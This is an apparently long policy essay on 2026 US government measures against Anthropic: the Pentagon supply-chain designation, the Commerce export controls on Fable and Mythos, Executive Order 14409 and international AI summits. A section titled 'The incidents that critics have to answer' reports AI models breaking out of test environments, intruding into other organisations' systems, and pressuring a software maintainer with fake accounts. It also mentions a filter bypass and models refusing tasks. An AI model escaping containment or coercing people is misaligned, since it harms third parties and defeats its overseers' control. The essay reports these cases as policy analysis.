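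In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended on the word "manipulate", which Katsas held does not imply a bad motive. He counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he feared a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and broke with the company only over a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant hostile or deceptive acts, and that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

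Both courts could be right about the law, since they were interpreting different words. The Defense Department itself told the appeals court on 3 September that the two designations were distinct (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). The courts' disagreements about the facts are harder to reconcile.

Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms of use, while Katsas thought it could enforce them through training and pointed to tasks that Claude had refused. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the problems behind those refusals, and that in one case the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Katsas's worry is still reasonable, since whoever trains the next model could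 train it to refuse an order, but it applies equally to every company that supplies the Pentagon with AI.

The other disagreement is about motive. Michael's email of 4 March makes it hard to believe that he thought Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. The email is consistent with Katsas's account, because a contract dispute can be settled by signing an agreement. But the contract dispute doesn't explain why the punishment was so broad. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another supplier, and has no need to cut the first one off from bootmakers and housing regulators. Lin was considering those wider measures, whereas the appeals court was reviewing only the section 4713 designation. Retaliation better explains the wider measures, though the contract dispute may be enough to explain the designation.

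Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request, along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The judges had not yet answered.

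### What the designation achieved

The designation was extraordinary. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either statute, and Lin traced section 3252 to fears that foreign intelligence services and terrorists would tamper with equipment.

It is hard to identify a shared danger that the designation reduced. The appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern that Claude might not follow instructions. A model that follows instructions is more useful to an army, but whether it is safer for anyone else depends on what the army tells it to do. The measure also did not restrain state power. It punished a rich company for trying to keep two limits on the state, which then turned to suppliers that would not insist on them.

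The best defence of Hegseth's position is democratic. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier with a veto over military operations would have power that nobody had given it. According to Michael, Anthropic's executives said in December that officials would have to telephone for permission to cross a red line, which would be intolerable in the middle of a battle. But Michael is an interested witness, and refusing to sell something for a particular purpose is very different from commanding troops. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its terms of use, and the company had offered several times to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

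Hegseth made the decision, and the official who assessed the risk had negotiated against Anthropic. But the company could contest the decision in court. Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which was quick compared with most of the emergencies since 2001, and her injunction is now permanent.

The section 4713 designation has no end date. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. Anthropic could afford the loss, since investors valued it at $965 billion in May. OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, gained some of the business. The government's gain will last longer if the appeals court's reading of the law stands, because the next company to object to a military use will negotiate knowing that it could be designated too. One National Law Review article points out that officials could now designate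 a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Another, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, predicts that officials could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in the government's way.

### Eighteen days in June

The government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, a month after the designation, the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited group and Fable 5, the same underlying model with filters to block dangerous security work, to the public. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank. A week before the release, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which made such reviews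 voluntary.

About a day before the order, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable that got past some of its filters. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that the matter reached the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Amazon had something to lose by speaking up, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and rents it computers. It would say only that governments often ask its advice on security.

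The accounts of the phone calls on Friday 12 June come from people with a stake in the dispute. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official says Anthropic did not take the problem seriously and claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also says officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving details of the problem.

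The letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. The company disabled both models for every customer that night but kept its older models running.

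Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and the two sides met almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick cited "significant progress" (*Fable's Return and Fallout*) and let the company supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable stayed off. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

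- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

### Was access to a model an export?

Commerce normally publishes a rule when it wants companies to get a licence for exporting something. It can impose the requirement faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, stating that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

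The order also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If an Indian engineer working in Texas reads the controlled plans of a jet engine, the law treats the release of the plans as an export to India, even though nothing has crossed a border. Without this rule, Commerce could hardly have claimed authority over foreigners already in the United States.

The deemed-export theory works for Anthropic's foreign engineers, who may handle Fable's weights, but much less well for its customers. When a customer types a question, a computer belonging to Anthropic or one of its suppliers runs the model and sends back an answer, so the customer never receives the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Commerce Department explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department had also classed cloud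 computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein warns that barring the foreign engineers could have kept out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

Commerce had two possible replies. The first was that access might eventually give away the technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled people can work backwards from it to the original code, and distillation looks similar. The second reply was that an answer helping somebody build a cyberweapon might be controlled information. That would justify controls on such answers, but the order covered the models as a whole. To defend so wide a ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which was the point in dispute.

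Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text made Commerce's case look weaker. Officials had cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. They did not say what military-intelligence use they feared. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think existing law covered it.

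Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that no statute could have authorised the order and that a model's answers are the kind of informational material that sanctions law protects. Legion probably challenged Commerce's authority rather than its judgement because export controls are exempt from most court review. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit. A month after the suit, Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled, so officials can try the same theory again.

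### Precaution, retaliation or improvisation

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable could be used as a working cyberweapon, that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a last resort. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access Mythos's full abilities. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a reported fear that a group linked to China might exploit the flaw, but this rests on anonymous sources. Anthropic had itself presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (Kahn (2026), in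 *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, said the method was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws with their safeguards in place. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* offers some outside support, quoting a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said the testers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". R Street favours light regulation, and one reviewer does not settle a technical dispute, but neither the government nor Amazon published evidence of anything worse. Incomplete evidence can justify a precaution for a day or two, since an official who has just heard about a possible cyberweapon cannot wait months for a full study, but this order lasted 18 days.

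People who suspected retaliation could point to events that spring. Michael had called Amodei a liar with "a god-complex", and Sacks had accused Anthropic of scaring people to capture its regulators. Hegseth said the June order proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

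Later events count against this reading. One of Anthropic's investors made the complaint, and the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, acted. Within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The government then lifted the controls while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to ruin the company. Spite probably made officials quicker to believe the worst and slower to talk. The official who spoke to Fox Business complained of a lack of trust, which three months of litigation would explain on both sides.

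Improvisation would explain more of the details, including the 90-minute deadline, the badly chosen regulation and a ban on Britons and Canadians in response to a fear about hostile hackers. The administration had just chosen voluntary reviews, so when a report of danger arrived, it had no agreed way to check it and no milder order to give. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* makes this diagnosis in its title. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly on AI policy for Trump, told Kahn's readers that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He found it absurd either way, since the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

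Rasser, who wants Congress to create an agency for such cases, argues that the real failure was the lack of a procedure, whoever was right about the flaw. Anthropic had asked for something similar. Amodei had called for compulsory testing by outsiders two days before the letter, and the company's protest repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set by law. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules it helped to design, but it had at least asked for them before it needed them. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, leaves open whether the order answered a legitimate concern or was out of proportion to it (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). On the public evidence, officials reacted to a real but unmeasured problem with the only tool they could use by Friday evening.

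### Less danger, or only more control?

Fable was shut down for 18 days, which prevented people from misusing it but also from using it to repair software. How much danger this removed depends on what the flaw allowed users to do. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, attackers lost very little, because an equally good tool was still on sale. If the officials who spoke to Fox Business were right, the shutdown may have kept a serious weapon from criminals. The order applied only to foreigners, so American criminals would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were foreign.

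The changes that remained after the shutdown are better evidence. Fable returned with new filters that block more security work, according to The Edge Singapore. It also routes some routine coding and debugging to an older, weaker model, as RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes. These changes probably did make Fable harder to abuse, though nobody has published a measure of how much, and they made it less useful to honest programmers. It is also unclear whether they required an emergency order. Anthropic's side says the company never refused to fix anything, while the government's side says it did, and there is no neutral record of the calls.

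The order bound a powerful company, but only one, and it left federal agencies with better access than the public. After Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, selected agencies could use Mythos 5 while ordinary customers were still waiting for Fable. A handful of cabinet members and their staff had decided on the order in about a day, and the evidence Anthropic received was verbal. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating in private, and no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

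The June order did better than the designation on the fourth test because it ended quickly. But the government kept influence over Anthropic that is less visible than an emergency law. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. Lutnick announced that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)), although no statute required his approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that American companies now needed permission to release a frontier model. Commerce had in effect withdrawn a licence, as the agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have done, but without a published standard or a right of appeal.

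Foreign governments and customers learned how dependent they were. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch", although Christakis doubts that the order was aimed at Europe. Amazon, which had reported the flaw, gained a little influence over what future reports lead to, because Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypassed safeguard is. None of Anthropic's reported commitments has an end date.

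## Government review and restricted access to the strongest models, 2026

Anthropic began restricting access to its strongest model two months before the government intervened. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and withheld it from the public. This was an exception at the time, but by the end of the year developers of the strongest American models commonly gave access first to security agencies, then to chosen organisations and finally to the public.

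### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. Its partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the security firm CrowdStrike, would use Mythos Preview to search for weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything similar. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the harm to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The warning used the language of a securitising move, but Anthropic needed nobody's consent because it was only withholding its own product. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the case the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

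By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. These findings are the best evidence from 2026 that restricted access can protect people, because repairing a browser protects its users in every country, including those who had no access to the model.

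However, the figure counts flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until somebody repairs it. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress. A long list of unrepaired flaws is also a target for theft. The partners at first had to keep their findings confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic let them publish in May, which gave outsiders a chance to learn from the findings.

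Government officials were influencing who could use a private company's model before they had any rule on the subject. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

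Mythos Preview is a different model from Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department's order of 12 June briefly shut down.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security in May but called off the signing, complaining that the order got in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) runs to three pages, and much of it concerns ordinary cyber defence. It directs agencies to protect their own networks, sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and is meant to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

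The more unusual section, on frontier models, gives three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

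The same section asks officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The text places the 30 days before the developer's planned release to *other* trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government therefore gets the model before the chosen firms do. Since there is no stated limit on how long those firms may have the model to themselves, the public could wait much longer than a month.

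The order also says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section and does not limit powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's models without breaching the disclaimer. A later clause says that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government.

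People who read the executive order closely thought it mild. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described it as an admission that the administration had to do something, "no matter how timid". Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had earlier suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the order stopped well short of that. Lawfare had called the review section of an earlier draft "conspicuously hands-off".

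### An approval that no law required

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was the first test of how voluntary the arrangement was. The newsletter thezvi recounts in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that Sam Altman told his staff in late June that the government would approve access to the model customer by customer. An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI launched a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said publicly that this was not how he wanted to release models in the long run. In early July the administration approved a broad launch.

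On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework and would not publish it. The order had made the benchmark and the threshold secret but had not classified the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House did not intend to "broadcast" everything unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At a meeting on 4 August, officials showed companies the final version but did not let them scan or photograph it, so those who had to apply it worked largely from memory.

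Most of what the public knows about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

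Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing. He made the argument in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. Conner argues that the White House now acts as a licensing agency for frontier models, deciding what standard they must meet, who may have them early and when everyone else may buy them, although Congress never gave it that power. No single step amounts to a licence, but after the June order against Anthropic, any company that receives a request knows it may face a similar order if it refuses.

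Conner also describes how a president could abuse the arrangement. Officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election and leave out the Democratic one. They could also delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but under a secret framework outsiders would not know if they happened. Conner still accepts that a government may sometimes have to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

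Conner describes how officials behaved, while the readers who found the order mild describe its text, so both can be right. His account explains why OpenAI accepted a procedure that Altman disliked. The evidence for a settled system is weaker because it rests mainly on one shutdown and one delayed launch. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and said it would at first limit the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It may have done so because officials expected it, because it was sensible, or both.

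### The task force and the accord

In the autumn the administration made these dealings more formal. Trump had started to call AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it until about mid-February 2027 to report. It also commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

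The task force's members are mostly senior officials, including the vice president and the treasury secretary. Pete Hegseth is a member and Emil Michael is a vice chair, so the two men who led the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic now help shape policy for the whole industry. David Sacks takes part from outside government and co-chairs the advisory council that will write the risk study. According to a Wall Street Journal account of the charter, relayed in the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, industry remains the main manager of risk, and the task force recommends ways to strengthen the federal response using the government's existing powers.

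Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024. Clayton's view makes the task force an awkward judge of whether anyone should slow down.

On the day Trump changed the government's vocabulary, he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, have four layers of protection: controls on what the models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

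The agreement has no penalties, but it now has deadlines. On 3 December the companies told the task force that they would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but their ability to judge the audit will depend on what the companies publish.

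### The incidents that critics have to answer

In July 2026, without being told to, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has disclosed a test in which a model went beyond its intended limits.

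Another incident happened that month while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. According to the institute's October report, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

These cases weaken the claim that frightened officials and self-interested companies invented the danger. They also involved no human enemy, unlike most threats that governments have securitised. On 16 October three American agencies published voluntary guidance that coined the term "control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets past its operator's limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the computer system is the source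 of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident it is the target. The guidance is a clear case of risk-based securitisation, since it advises organisations to assume that agents will often find the gaps in their defences, and to prepare drills and ways of stopping the agents.

But the incidents are weak support for the government's review. They happened during testing, while the framework covers models that are about to be released. Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to public release. The framework also has no procedure for reporting accidents to the public, and Congress has not passed a law requiring one. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The British case also complicates the case for more official testing, because the testers themselves have to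 keep the model contained.

### Who is inside and who is outside

Each restriction creates a group with early access and a group that waits.

| Group | Access to the strongest closed models | Influence on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| US security agencies | Up to 30 days before other partners, if the developer agrees | Set the threshold and review the models |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | They own them | Commented on the draft framework |
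| Approved American organisations | Before the public | Little that is visible |
| Allied governments | Uncertain, and apparently case by case | Little that is visible |
| Independent researchers and small firms | After public release, unless a developer picks them | None |
| Users of open-weight models | Same as the public, though they have weaker models nobody can switch off | None |

About 100 organisations had approved access to the strongest models by August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers this list perhaps the most consequential part of the process, because a firm that can search its code with a better model than its competitors have gains a real advantage. She grants that reviewing these models before release is reasonable in principle. But governments have long published the thresholds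 at which encryption and computer hardware come under export control, while keeping their assessment methods secret, and she sees no reason to treat AI differently. Firms that officials did not brief may also stay out of the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

Allies share the alarm. In June, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement that AI would change cyberattacks within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. It is less certain whether those countries may have access to the models. The framework does not make clear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments at all.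 When Commerce lifted its controls on Mythos 5, it confined the model to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Yet the British institute was testing Mythos 5 in July. Close allies seem to get access when Washington or a company finds it convenient, without any rule they can rely on. Other countries are less likely to get access, although they run much of the same software.

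Independent researchers have lost a source of information as well. The American testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally (in Spanish, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Some think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear that officials will alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes.

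The framework does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, and explicitly places no restrictions on them once they are released. This lets students and small firms keep using the models they depend on, and it is realistic about weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. Some legislators want to restrict users instead. A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in October would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

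The exclusion limits what the arrangement can achieve. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so when a company withholds a dangerous ability, defenders gain perhaps that many months to make repairs. Glasswing used such a period well. Once open models have the same ability, keeping researchers away from the closed version no longer protects anyone and the restriction ought to lapse, but neither the order nor the framework, as reported, provides for that.

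### Models that stay inside the company

The sharpest division in access may soon be between the companies and everyone else. In November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. Some of these models had been hard to control in tests. A few insiders wanted training to stop, and others were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

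Anthropic's answer is hard to fault after a summer in which models escaped from test environments. But an unreleased model can still write the company's code, help to build its successor and get onto the internet. It would also fall largely outside the government's review, because the 30-day period comes before a planned release. In June, when officials held back GPT-5.6, one commentator predicted that slowing releases without slowing training would steadily widen the gap between what the public can use and what the laboratories have. A company that kept its best model for itself might be acting out of caution, but it would still gain an advantage over every competitor, customer and government that had to use an older one.

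### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems or explain the methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the new American "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

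Three days earlier, the national cyber director and two security agencies had urged a faster move to those standards. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the three saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but expected criminals and hostile states to acquire similar AI capabilities. Both companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

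Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July it published two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people rely on now, and publishing a method before users can switch would help thieves first. Security researchers normally warn the maker of a flawed product privately and give it time to fix the flaw.

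A mathematical weakness has no single maker to warn, and the companies chose to tell one government first. That government's experts include the NSA, which could use the same knowledge to read other countries' messages. The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Other governments and independent cryptographers have to trust the announcement or work out the weaknesses themselves. Yet the companies' own statement says that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, which works best when everybody can see the attempts.

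However, anyone can adopt the remedy, because the post-quantum standards are public. A bank in Nairobi or New York can switch to them without knowing how the old cryptography fails. The measure therefore protects people collectively even though a small group controls the knowledge. Much depends on whether the companies publish their methods once the switch is well under way, and they have not announced a date.

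### Protection, power and habit

Executive Order 14409 took the common form of a president's instructions to agencies, and nobody declared an emergency. However, it was highly unusual for officials to decide which customers could use a private company's product when no statute required it. By the autumn, early government access and a waiting period for the public seemed much less remarkable. This pattern would fit the Paris School's account of securitisation, since security powers had grown through meetings, lists and requests.

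The protection has been uneven. Glasswing helped find thousands of serious flaws, and the December warning gives people time to replace weak cryptography, but both depended heavily on companies choosing to hold something back. There is no public evidence that the government's review has caught a danger developers had missed, and secrecy makes such evidence unlikely to appear. The review also places only weak limits on the powerful, because developers may decline to take part. The order calls for limits on how agencies use the models they see early, but those limits are not public.

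The NSA director decides which models qualify, and there is no appeal. A company that gives in to a request also has no formal decision to challenge in court. Anthropic could challenge the supply-chain designations because Hegseth had signed them, but officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's customers were in a weaker position, since nobody had to tell those left off the access list why they were excluded.

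It is too early to call this entrenchment, although the order has no expiry date and the task force may extend its 120 days or pass its work to a permanent agency. The next president could revoke the order with one signature, as Trump revoked Biden's, and the testing centre has about $10 million a year and no permanent head. Those involved have so far gained mostly expectations and connections. Agencies expect to see models first, the three leading developers have a say in the rules, and approved firms get a head start.

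Congress could make these gains permanent or limit them. A bill that Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make NSA review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Companies would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. The bill would grant much more power than the voluntary framework does on paper, but it would do so through a public law, and a company could release its model if the government had not finished its review within 60 days.

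## Joint restraint by states and companies, 2023–2026

No international agreement limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Governments and companies have discussed such limits since 2023, and fear of extinction brought rival states into the same discussions. So far they have agreed to share some information, test models and keep people involved in military decisions, but almost none of these commitments are enforceable.

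### Four summits and the United Nations

Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more followed, each in a different country.

| Summit | What came of it | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The United States, China and 27 other signatories recognised serious risks from the most advanced AI | Most countries, which had no invitation | Several governments set up institutes to test models |
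| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set | China's government, though one Chinese company signed | Most of the companies published safety policies, and some later loosened them |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed open and inclusive AI | The United States and Britain | Both countries renamed their safety institutes |
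| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed voluntary cooperation | Few large countries | Switzerland agreed to host the next summit in 2027 |

None of these texts is legally binding. The Seoul promise came closest to restraint, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a model it had already paid for. The Bletchley Declaration, which Wasil and Durgin quote, at least included a warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". As more countries signed, the declarations contained less about catastrophe. The organisers also renamed the meetings, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit to AI Impact Summit.

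The UN General Assembly, which includes every state, passed its first resolution on AI, an American proposal, without a vote in March 2024. In August 2025 it created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military uses, and neither can make rules. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

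One AI treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed it. But the treaty concerns human rights and democracy, and states need not apply it to anything they do for national security.

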